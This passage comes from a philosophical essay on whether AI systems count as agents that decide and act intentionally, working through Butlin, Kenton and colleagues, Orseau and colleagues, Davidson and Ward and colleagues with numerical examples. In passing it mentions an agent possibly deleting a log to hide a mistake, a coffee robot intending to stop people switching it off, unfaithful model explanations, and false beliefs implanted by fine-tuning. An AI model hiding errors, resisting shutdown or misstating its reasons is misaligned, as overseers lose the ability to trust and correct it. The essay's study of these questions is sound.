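where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action that currently looks best there, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that opening a door in a video game scores nothing, but the room behind it contains a coin worth 10 points, and the system has already learned what the coin is worth. With γ at 0.9 and the estimate for the door still at 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for opening the door goes up, although opening it has never scored a point. Butlin calls behaviour of this kind instrumental, and proposes that learning it is what makes reinforcement learners agents and image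 classifiers not.

Whether the bacterium *E. coli* counts as an agent depends on whether evolution can take the place of learning. An individual *E. coli* inherits its tendency to swim towards food and hasn't learned that doing so is worthwhile. Dennett complained that Dretske had not made clear why learning should matter more than evolution or design. One reply is that without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying, and it can only persuade people who are already sure that thermostats and plants are not agents. Chess engines raise the same difficulty, since a self-taught engine and one with hand-written rules may find the same winning sacrifice.

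*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, summarises Butlin's later verdicts on whether language models are agents. A chat model that has only learned to predict text is a borderline case. A model that developers have also tuned by reinforcement learning qualifies, with the reservation that its training rewards single replies. It therefore learns to choose words that produce a good reply, but doesn't learn which replies lead to a good conversation. Language-model agents that store memories and draw lessons from them qualify more clearly. Developers have since begun to reward models for completing multi-step tasks, which weakens the reservation about single replies.

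### Habit and goal-directed control

Instrumental learning can consist of repeating what has worked, without any prediction of what will happen. Imagine a rat in a box with two levers. Lever A yields food with probability 0.8 and lever B yields water with probability 0.6, and each is worth 1 to the rat. One way to choose is to store a value for each lever, learned from experience. These values settle at about 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so the rat prefers A. Another way is to store what each lever leads to separately from what each outcome is worth, and to multiply them when the time comes to choose:

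value of A = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

value of B = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

Both methods favour A. Now suppose the rat eats its fill, so that food is worth 0. The stored values are still 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so a rat that relies on them goes to A. A rat that recomputes gets 0.8 × 0 = 0 for A and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for B, so it goes to B. Choosing by stored action values is called habitual control, and choosing by recomputing is called goal-directed control. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* points out that this distinction corresponds to one between forms of model-free and model-based reinforcement learning.

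A stored value eventually falls to match the new outcome, but only if the rat keeps pressing A and getting nothing it wants. If each press moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards 0, it falls from 0.8 to 0.72, then 0.648, then 0.583, and the rat switches to B after three worthless presses. To tell the two methods apart, experimenters therefore have to prevent this relearning. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then made some of them ill after they had eaten the pellets. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, these rats pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets, so their pressing was at least partly goal-directed. Adams (1982) reported that rats with much longer training kept pressing even after the pellets had been paired with illness.

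A chess engine that searches ahead has a clear form of goal-directed control. If a programmer reverses its scoring so that lost positions count as good, it will play to lose from its next move. A network that has only learned which moves tend to win, and plays them without searching, will keep playing to win until someone retrains it. A thermostat has no separate representations of the outcomes of its outputs and the value of those outcomes, and as far as anyone knows, neither does a bacterium.

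Nobody has shown that an infant of a few months chooses between toys by weighing outcomes. In a 2009 study by Ben Kenward and colleagues, small children learned to press a button to get an object out of a box, and the experimenters then made the object more valuable to some of them. Two-year-olds in that group were more likely than other two-year-olds to try to get it back. Children of 14 and 19 months showed no such difference, though perhaps they had not learned what the button did, or the object had not become more valuable to them.

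The adult on her way to work has goal-directed control but doesn't always use it. If her office has moved and she turns towards the old building, she is relying on something like the rat's stored values. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines the essential property of agency as the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions. She has that ability, so she meets the definition, and it would be a mistake to also require that she use it every time she acts. The turn is still her action, and a police officer would be right to stop her if she ran a red light while making it.

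Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons. A reason for an action is a fact that counts in its favour, given the agent's goals. For a thirsty rat, the fact that lever B leads to water is a reason to press it. A model-based system represents such facts in a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. It selects actions using this function and its estimates of how good those states are. Butlin concludes that such a system acts on the basis of facts that favour its actions, and so acts for reasons.

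A system that stores only action values doesn't meet the condition set by this argument. The fact that lever A used to lead to food explains why the stored value for A is high, but nothing in the system represents that fact. *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) illustrates a similar difference with a missed lecture. Oversleeping may be the reason why someone missed it, but it isn't a reason for which they did anything.

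Dung replies that Butlin has only described goal-directed control under another name. The brain also calculates the outcomes of possible movements without a person being able to notice or reflect on it, and if calculation were enough, behaviour driven by it might count as intentional action. Whether acting on predicted outcomes is intentional action depends on what else intentional action requires, such as beliefs. The objection is weaker if the question is only whether the system decided between the levers. The system compared the levers by their outcomes and would have chosen differently if the comparison had come out differently, which is a good part of what people mean by deciding.

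It is harder to tell whether a language model makes any such comparison. A capable model that is told the food has become worthless will very likely choose lever B, but it may be working out what the levers are worth or continuing the text as people who reason about such puzzles usually do. According to the *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* slides, Butlin regards it as an open empirical question whether models have acquired practical reasoning as a by-product of learning to predict text. Behaviour on unfamiliar puzzles is some evidence, but better evidence would come from inside the network. An investigator could look for separate representations of what each lever yields and of what the outcome is worth, alter one of them, and see whether the choice changes accordingly.

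### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, its rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions influenced the world differently. Applying this test doesn't require examining the system's internal workings. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, so it meets the definition.

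Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse decides to go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

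P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Choosing left gives the remaining 0.30 chance of cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese should go right. An experimenter then changes q to 0.1, lets the mouse find out over many trials, and checks whether its policy changes. Choosing right now gives 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30, so the mouse should switch to left. The experimenter can instead leave the cheese mostly on the right and change p to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slips. The chance of cheese from choosing right again falls to 0.30, so the mouse should choose left, because it will usually slip to the right.

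To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues use a causal graph with two layers. One layer contains what happens in a single trial: the mouse's decision D, its position X and its payoff U. The other contains the mechanisms behind these variables: the mouse's policy and the numbers p and q. If changing p or q changes the policy, the graph has an arrow from that number to the policy. These arrows are the evidence that D is a decision and U is its objective. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has set off, wouldn't provide this evidence, because the mouse would have no chance to adapt.

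A thermostat fails the test because it would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process of most reinforcement learners as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but usually not the finished policy, which no longer changes. These verdicts depend on where one draws the boundary of the system.

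This test is easier to pass than the one with the sated rat. A rat with only stored values would pass because it adapts after a few presses with bad results, and Kenton and colleagues allow the mouse to learn by repetition. Babies about ten weeks old also pass. In 1969 Carolyn Rovee and David Rovee tied a ribbon from each baby's ankle to a mobile above the cot, and the babies kicked more when their kicks moved the mobile. They adapted to the effects of their actions, even if they didn't compare outcomes before kicking.

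The condition that the system is aware of the change matters a lot, because people can read about a change and animals can discover it, but there is no obvious way to inform a thermostat. A frozen language model is an exception to what Kenton and colleagues say about finished policies. Its weights don't change, but if the prompt explains that the "delete" command now saves files, the model may immediately use the command differently. MacDermott and colleagues put language models in the highest of Dennett's four classes of adaptive system, those that learn from others, partly because people can teach them through the prompt. They also propose measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, not only whether it does. For example, a human who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur.

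### Comparing two descriptions

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, only watch what a system does. They turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer compares two hypotheses about a sequence of behaviour. On the "device" hypothesis, the system follows some rule that maps inputs to outputs. On the "agent" hypothesis, it does what best serves some goal, with occasional mistakes. If the observer starts out giving each hypothesis a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

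P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the agent hypothesis assigned to the behaviour in advance, and M_d is the probability that the device hypothesis assigned to it. Each is an average over many specific goals or rules.

Orseau and colleagues use a small grid in which a triangle can move in four directions among four coloured balloons. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose there is only one balloon, and the triangle takes six steps towards it along an empty row without reaching it. At each step, an agent that wants the balloon makes the best of the four moves with probability 1 − ε and each of the others with probability ε/3, where ε is its error rate. The observer doesn't know ε, so they average the probability of six best moves, (1 − ε)⁶, over all values of ε from 0 to 1. This gives M_g = 1/7.

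In this set-up, a device's move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. The triangle was in the same situation all six times, with an empty cell ahead and its last move in the same direction. The observer averages over every way a device could divide its probability among the four moves in that situation, which gives M_d = 3! × 6!/9! = 1/84. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then (1/7)/(1/7 + 1/84), or about 0.92.

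If the triangle makes the same six moves with the balloon behind it, M_d is still 1/84, but every move is now a mistake for an agent that wants the balloon. M_g is therefore the average of (ε/3)⁶, which is 1/5103, and the probability that the triangle is an agent falls to about 0.016. The same movements can thus lead to a different verdict depending on what the triangle was moving towards.

The result also depends on which goals the observer has thought of. If the observer had included the goal of getting away from the balloon, the second walk would look much more like an agent's behaviour. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

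They also identify a problem with the general version of their method, where a device can be any computer program and shorter programs have higher prior probability. A program can contain a planner, so anything that can be described as an agent can also be described as a device containing a planner. If the planner takes c bits to write, the evidence can never favour "agent" by more than 2ᶜ to 1. They suggest penalising programs for computing time, which reduces the problem. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that they tested the method only in small gridworlds.

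Neither team tested most of the seven cases, so many of the verdicts below are extrapolations.

| Case | Adapts when its actions have different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Better described as an agent than as a device (Orseau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, unless its designers count as part of it | Too close to call |
| Bacterium | Hardly within its lifetime, but its descendants may | Close, since a short rule about tumbling predicts it well |
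| Chess engine | Yes, if someone enters the new rules | Yes, since "it wants to win" is far shorter than the program |
| Chat model, one prompt | Yes, if the prompt describes the change | Depends on which goals the observer considers |
| Language-model agent | Often, when the change shows up in its results | Usually, if the observer knows the task |
| Infant | Yes, for simple effects | Yes, when it reaches for a toy |
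| Adult acting from habit | Yes, once she notices | Close on an ordinary day, when a list of turns predicts her route |

The two tests give different results for the move-suggesting network in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo when it plays without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues count it as a strong candidate for the intentional stance because a description of its weights would be enormous, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the finished network isn't an agent, because it would play the same moves even if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method considers only what a system actually does, and so may classify a rock that happens to fit a pipe as an agent. They add that the method doesn't help when only a few behaviours are possible, because there is nothing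 to compress.

Kenton and colleagues have the stronger case if the question is about decisions. The claim that someone decided to turn left is partly a claim about what she would have done if the left turn had led somewhere else, and a record of what she did can't establish that. But their experiments require control over the system's surroundings and a way for the system to learn of the changes. Orseau and colleagues' method can be used with only a record of past behaviour.

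### Deliberation and ties

People sometimes reserve "decision" for choices that someone has thought over. The philosopher Danielle Swanepoel holds a demanding view of this kind, which, like the standard conception, ties agency to acting with intent, and so to beliefs and desires. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object that such a view excludes most animals as well as machines. It would also exclude infants if having a belief requires being able to consider whether it is true.

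In 2024 Swanepoel and Corks proposed a more specific test, based on how ties between options are broken. Suppose someone has to choose between teaching and another job, and finds the reasons for each equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that she can create a new reason by committing herself to one of them. Once she commits to teaching, the fact that it is her vocation becomes a reason to choose it. Swanepoel and Corks call the ability to create such a reason a hallmark of agency and argue that current AI systems lack it. When two moves have the same score, for instance, a chess engine may take the first one in its list or pick one at random.

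People often break ties in the same way. Someone who needs one of twenty identical tins of tomatoes takes one, and it would be absurd for her to commit herself to it. In 1977 Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking, as opposed to choosing. That year Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Of the shoppers, 40% preferred the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Asked why, they mentioned the quality of the stockings and never their position. The shoppers seem to have broken a tie by something like a fixed rule and supplied a reason afterwards.

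Swanepoel and Corks can reply that people have the ability to create reasons even if they don't use it when choosing between stockings. It is difficult, though, to check whether a machine has this ability. Suppose a language-model agent has to choose between two equally good software libraries, picks one at random, and writes in its notes that the project uses that library. The note then counts against switching, and the agent rejects later suggestions that don't fit it. This resembles a commitment, at least in its effects. Anyone who denies that it is one must point to something besides the effects, probably that the person cares about her vocation and the program doesn't care about the library. That may well be true, but then the difference between them is caring, and the tie was only a way to reveal it.

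Many language models now write out considerations for and against an option before they answer. It would be odd to deny that this is anything like deliberation just because it takes the form of text, but the written considerations, like the shoppers' explanations, may not reflect what produced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

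### Whether it is up to the system

van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, requires that something be "up to" an agent. She takes the idea from the philosopher Helen Steward, who says that agents settle things. An animal has to eat, for example, but it settles when to eat, which route to take to the food and how fast to swallow it. Van Lier concedes that people also do much automatically, such as breathing, or walking while they think about something else. They can usually intervene in these activities, however, even if they don't. The adult driving to work from habit meets this condition easily, since she could turn right at the next junction if she wanted to.

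van Lier and Muñoz-Gil develop the idea into a threshold for agency. What an agent does depends on its own history, on what it is able to do, and on its environment, and its actions change all of these in turn. An agent also develops new goals while it pursues those it started with. A capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may go on to try the stone on other objects. A single-celled organism falls short of the threshold because its reactions depend on what kind of organism it is and not on what it has learned as an individual.

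Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think language-model agents also fall short, because people prepare them for particular tasks and prescribe what they should learn. They make a partial exception for the characters in a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. A language model controls each character, and the program stores what happens to the character and uses it in later plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one can argue that these characters are genuine agents within the simulation. But a language-model agent that works for hours and keeps notes has a history in much the same sense, and its environment is the real internet. If Park's characters qualify, the only apparent reason to exclude a long-running coding agent is that people set its task, which is a poor reason to deny that something acts, as the case of Ernie showed.

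van Lier doesn't claim that anything is truly up to the systems she has in mind. She says that if things appear to be up to a system, it makes sense to call it an agent. She describes the appearance with a phrase from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, "indeterminate determinability", which means that the agent follows stable patterns but can always depart from them. This is a weak test for machines, because a system may look unpredictable only because the observer doesn't understand it. Most people can't predict a chess engine's next move, while a friend who has ordered the same dish every Friday for ten years is completely predictable, and the order is still up to her.

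Van Lier asks whether language models meet the description. Their calculations supply the stable pattern, and random sampling supplies the departures from it. In an example from van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, a model might continue "A cat is" with "an animal" 90% of the time and "cute" 10% of the time. A program draws a random number between 0 and 1, then writes "an animal" if the number is below 0.9 and "cute" if it isn't. Few people would call this draw a decision, and *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) rejects the claim that language models have agency.

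### Determined systems and determined people

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, denies that AI systems decide anything. In his view, agency requires one's own intention, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision, and responsibility. He argues that AI systems get their intentions from outside and behave deterministically. When their results vary, as ChatGPT's do, it is because developers deliberately built in randomness, so the developers made the decision.

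Rehak is right that randomness doesn't turn an output into a decision. Most programs use pseudorandom numbers, which a formula produces from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose engineers replaced the formula with a device that measures radioactive decay. If decay is truly random, as physicists think, the model's output would no longer be determined in advance, but that wouldn't make it a decision.

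His claim that the developers made the decision is less convincing. Someone who tosses a coin to choose a restaurant decides to toss it but doesn't decide how it lands. Similarly, AlphaGo's developers decided how to train it but couldn't have chosen its moves, since it played far better than they did.

The same argument about determinism applies to people. If the laws of nature and the state of the world before a woman's birth determined that she would take a teaching job, no other outcome was possible for her either. If her choice instead depended on a random event in her brain, she had no more control over that event than a language model has over its random numbers. So either nobody ever decides anything, or some determined processes are decisions. Compatibilists take the second view, and usually say that a process is a decision because of how it works, for instance because it responds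 to reasons. A machine's processes could then qualify as decisions in the same way, even if the machine is deterministic.

Rehak's other conditions include a moment of conscious decision, which would exclude most present machines if, as he assumes, they aren't conscious. But an adult who turns left on a familiar route to work while thinking about lunch makes no conscious decision at the junction. Rehak could say that she decided earlier, when she set off or when she first chose the route. Her left turn would then be an action but not a decision, and a system might similarly perform many actions while making few decisions.

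Steward rejects compatibilism, arguing that no agent, human or animal, could exist in a fully determined world. She starts from the many creatures, cats included, that plainly seem to settle things for themselves, and infers that determinism is probably false. This reasoning only works for creatures that one already takes to be agents. It can't be used to test whether a language model is an agent, because whether the model settles anything is the point in dispute.

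## Intentional action

Someone who puts salt in her tea because she mistook it for sugar hasn't salted her tea intentionally, but we can still explain what she did by her desire for sweet tea and her belief that the bowl contained sugar. Most philosophers of action think that explanations of roughly this kind distinguish intentional action from other behavior. An experimenter can test whether a system's choices depend on their consequences without determining what the system believes. But if agency is the capacity to act intentionally, a machine is an agent only if it has beliefs and desires, or something close to them, and these cause what it does.

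### The right kind of cause

Donald Davidson set out this view in 1963. Speaks (2009), in *Objections to Davidson’s early causal theory*, states it as a set of conditions. A person A does something, φ, intentionally if and only if, for some property F,

(i) A has a favourable attitude towards actions that are F,

(ii) A believes that φ-ing is F, and

(iii) this belief and this attitude cause A, in the right way, to φ.

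The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* summarises Davidson's argument that the reasons people act on are causes of their actions. People often have several reasons for doing something but act on only one. Suppose a man is fond of his rich aunt and also hopes to inherit from her. Both are reasons to visit her, but he may go only for the money. Davidson thought this makes sense only if the man's hope of inheriting caused the visit and his fondness didn't.

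The words "in the right way" are needed because a belief and a desire can cause what a person wanted without the person doing it intentionally. Davidson's example is a climber holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack, and the other man falls. In a case from Roderick Chisholm, a nephew driving to his uncle's house to murder him accidentally kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew was at least driving intentionally, whereas the climber performed no action.

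Philosophers have proposed many accounts of how a belief and desire must cause a movement for it to be an action, but none has won general agreement. Davidson was pessimistic about finding one. Harry Frankfurt thought the trouble came from looking at what happens before a movement instead of during it. In his view, someone acts when she guides the movement while it is happening. A defender of Davidson can accept this and require the belief and desire to keep causing the movement until it ends. Frankfurt answered with the example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill at a speed that suits him. The driver does nothing to the car, but he is guiding it because he would brake if it went too fast.

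Frankfurt distinguished movements that a creature guides from movements that only a mechanism inside it guides, such as the widening of its pupils in the dark. He thought even a spider guides its legs, and it's hard to believe that a spider has beliefs and desires of the sort Davidson had in mind. One can test a machine for guidance by pushing it off course and seeing whether it corrects itself, but a car's cruise control would pass this test.

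Anscombe (1957) argued in *Intention* that an action is intentional if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the person can truthfully answer "I didn't know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary, like the spasm some people have as they fall asleep. It still applies if the answer is "for no particular reason", as someone might say when asked why she is doodling.

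To pass Anscombe's test, a person doesn't need a good answer to the question "Why?", but she does need to know what she is doing without having to look. Anscombe illustrates this with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine. If butter is on his own list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list. A person's knowledge of her own intentional actions relates to them in something like the way the shopper's list relates to his shopping.

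Unlike Davidson, Anscombe denied that calling an action intentional refers to an extra feature accompanying it. If she is right, anyone who looks inside a machine for the intention behind its behaviour may be looking for the wrong sort of thing. She also accepted that animals have intentions, though they can't answer questions. A cat stalking a bird fits the same form of description as a person hunting.

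### Habits and outbursts

Davidson's conditions are hard to apply to much of what people do. Someone driving to work by habit changes gear, brakes and signals without thinking. Some philosophers think it excessive to attribute a belief and a desire to the driver for each movement, when the driver's dispositions to respond to the road explain the movements just as well.

Defenders reply that the beliefs and desires needn't be conscious, and that a general intention to get to work sets off the routines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency gives Davidson's example of a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste, unaware of his reasons. Davidson thought it enough that the cook would have reasoned his way to adding the spice if he had been aware of them. On this reply the driver's actions still count as intentional, but it becomes harder to rule out machines for not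 consciously deliberating.

Rosalind Hursthouse's examples are more of a problem. People kick doors in anger and jump for joy, and a grieving man may roll around in his dead wife's clothes. According to *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, Hursthouse thinks most such actions are intentional, wouldn't have been done without the emotion, and involve a desire but no belief that the action is a means to something the person values. Someone who kicks a broken refrigerator wants it to work but doesn't think kicking it will help.

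When someone kicks a refrigerator in anger, one could say that she wants to express her anger and believes that kicking the refrigerator will do so. Speaks objects that in many cases nothing justifies ascribing this belief and desire to her. If Hursthouse is right, even human beings can act intentionally without the belief and desire that Davidson requires. This does little to show that machines can act intentionally, because an emotion takes the place of the missing belief, and machine emotions are at least as contentious as machine beliefs.

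### Derived meaning

To apply the standard theory to machines, one has to decide what it would take for a machine to have a belief. Davidson thought that only creatures with a language could have beliefs, which excludes cats and infants. Language models produce language fluently, but John Searle argued in 1980 that producing fluent language wouldn't be enough for a machine to have beliefs.

Searle imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters by their shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass out characters that they read as sensible answers. He doesn't understand any Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, since it also manipulates symbols by their shape. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he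 could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

On Searle's view, a computer's symbols have only derived meaning. Like the marks on a shopping list, they mean something because people use and interpret them, whereas a person's thought that it's raining has its meaning regardless of how anyone interprets it. On this view, a chess engine has numbers that its programmers interpret as meaning its queen is in danger, but it doesn't believe that its queen is in danger. Its moves can't be intentional, because it has no beliefs or desires to cause them.

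Daniel Dennett replied that human meaning is derived too. He described a drinks machine that enters a certain state whenever it receives an American quarter. If somebody moves it to Panama, a local coin of the same size and weight triggers the same state. Whether the state now means "quarter" or the local coin depends on what people use the machine for. Dennett argued that natural selection settles the meaning of our states in a similar way, by giving them functions. But natural selection doesn't interpret anything, so a follower of Searle can accept that our states have functions and still deny that their meaning depends on an interpreter.

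People also rely on one another for much of what their words mean. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet he meant elms when he said "elm" because other English speakers could tell the difference. A language model might mean elms by "elm" for the same reason, since it learned the word from what those speakers wrote. Searle could reply that Putnam already had thoughts of his own and had at least seen trees. That is a real difference, but it means that getting meanings from other people isn't the problem by itself.

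Searle stipulates that the answers from the room are perfect, so no machine's behaviour could ever count against his view. That is a drawback in a criterion, but it does not make the view false.

### The intentional stance

In Dennett's intentional stance, an observer predicts a system's behaviour by ascribing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. The observer doesn't need to know what is going on inside the system. Dennett contrasted this with predicting a thing's behaviour from the laws of physics, and with assuming that it will work as designed, which is how we predict an alarm clock. For Dennett, a system is a believer if the intentional stance can be used to predict its behaviour reliably. On this view, when a chess engine moves a threatened queen, it does so because it believes the queen is in danger.

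Dennett didn't think that being an intentional system made a machine responsible for what it does. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (Spiegel, 2024) explains that Dennett considered being an intentional system necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. Spiegel compares such machines to infants and complex animals, which we regard as having intentions without holding them to account.

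Most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who think a system has beliefs only if it has the right internal states with the right content. For a realist, successfully predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it is at most evidence that it has them. Anandi Hattiangadi takes a realist view of language models.

Dennett's intentional stance provides weaker evidence of intentional action than the chess example suggests. The method starts from the system's purpose, and everyone knows that a chess engine is built to win at chess. An observer can also assume that an animal wants food and safety. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about a neural network with a trillion parameters, whose training may have given it goals that its developers never intended.

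A language-model agent that deletes a log file halfway through a task might be freeing disk space, tidying up as programmers do, or hiding a mistake. The deletion is rational given any of these goals, but they lead to different predictions about what the agent will do next. An observer with enough freedom in choosing goals can describe any behaviour as the rational pursuit of something. The observer can try several goals and keep those that give good predictions, but then the main difficulty is finding the goals, and assuming that the agent is rational helps little with that.

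### A formal definition of intention

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what it does. A belief arises from evidence, combines with other beliefs, and leads to action when there is a suitable desire. On this view, a machine can have beliefs whether or not anyone interprets its states. Predictable behaviour isn't enough, because the machine must actually have states that play this role.

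*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. The paper gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car.

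For example, suppose the money is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage costs him 4, and he doesn't care about the car. Starting the fire is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to him, and not starting it is worth 0. If he were certain to get the money anyway, not starting the fire would be worth 10, which is more than 6, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, not starting the fire would still be worth 0, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

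More generally, an agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes of a set of variables Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed at the values it would have under π]

and no smaller set of variables would do. E[U] is the utility the agent expects, given its own beliefs. The full definition also fixes the outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent meant to cause them. For example, a video recommender that aims to keep people watching doesn't intend a viewer to keep the video running by falling asleep, because that would have happened whatever it showed.

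The definition uses sets because people often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, wants to look generous and wants the tax deduction, and no one reason would have been enough. If some combination of these outcomes were guaranteed anyway, keeping the money would be just as good as giving it, so she intends all three. She also gets a newsletter, but she doesn't intend to, since guaranteeing it would make no difference.

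The means to a goal also count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to stop people from switching it off before it finishes, because it could skip either step if that step's result were guaranteed.

Ward and colleagues' definition also gives the right result for the nephew. He doesn't believe that the pedestrian is his uncle, so he doesn't intend to kill his uncle by hitting him. The definition doesn't apply to the climber, because it covers only decisions and he never decided to let go. To use it, one must already know which of a system's movements result from its decisions, which is part of what Davidson wanted the phrase "in the right way" to settle.

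People also seem able to do something intentionally without intending to do it. Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water into a house, knows that someone has poisoned the water, and says that he is only doing his job. By Ward and colleagues' definition, he doesn't intend to poison anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) accepts this but still counts the poisoning as intentional. Ward and colleagues say that they aren't defining intentional action.

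Since it is hard to find out what a neural network believes, they also offer a behavioural test. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then behaves differently. If it does, it intended that outcome. They prove that the test agrees with the original definition for a system that always adapts optimally and only changes its policy when it benefits.

Researchers have applied the test to programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. One program kept running to the right even when the coin was placed directly in front of it, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in varied places, changed course to reach the coin, so it had intended to get it.

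Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana first, but continued when the user mentioned an apple instead.

Another trial shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives, since it stopped once his knowledge was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention led it to give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4.

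In these trials, any meaningful change in GPT-4's output counts as a change of policy. By that standard, a thermostat intends to warm the room because it switches off when another heater has warmed it, even though the thermostat follows the same rule throughout. GPT-4 could also be said to follow the same rule throughout, since its weights don't change when the prompt does. Researchers have to examine a model's internal workings to find out whether it has anything like a belief or an intention.

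### Beliefs and plans inside language models

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas and helped to produce the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The activity representing Texas was working as a premise, which is one function of a belief.

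Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model can absorb a false claim. They checked whether the model used the claim in problems several steps removed from it, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal states resembled those for facts it had already learned. Putting the claim in the prompt worked poorly. Models trained on many invented documents that treated the claim as true often passed all three tests, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge of the world. So some of what a model has learned is connected to the rest in roughly the way beliefs are, and the model does not just repeat whatever it last read.

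Lindsey and colleagues also found something like a plan in the model. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, it already had activity representing "rabbit", and the line it wrote led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green".

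Davidson originally thought that an intention consisted only of a belief and a desire. He later accepted that people can intend to do something before taking any step towards it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* entry describes. The "rabbit" activity worked like such an intention on a very small scale, since it was present in advance and shaped the words leading up to that word. But the plan covered only one line of verse, so it doesn't show that a model has lasting intentions.

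The evidence for desires is weaker. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices came closer to a single consistent ranking. That ranking could reflect what the model wants, or it could imitate the preferences people express in writing. To tell these apart, one would need to know whether the same ranking guides the model's actions when it has tools and is working on another task.

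### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

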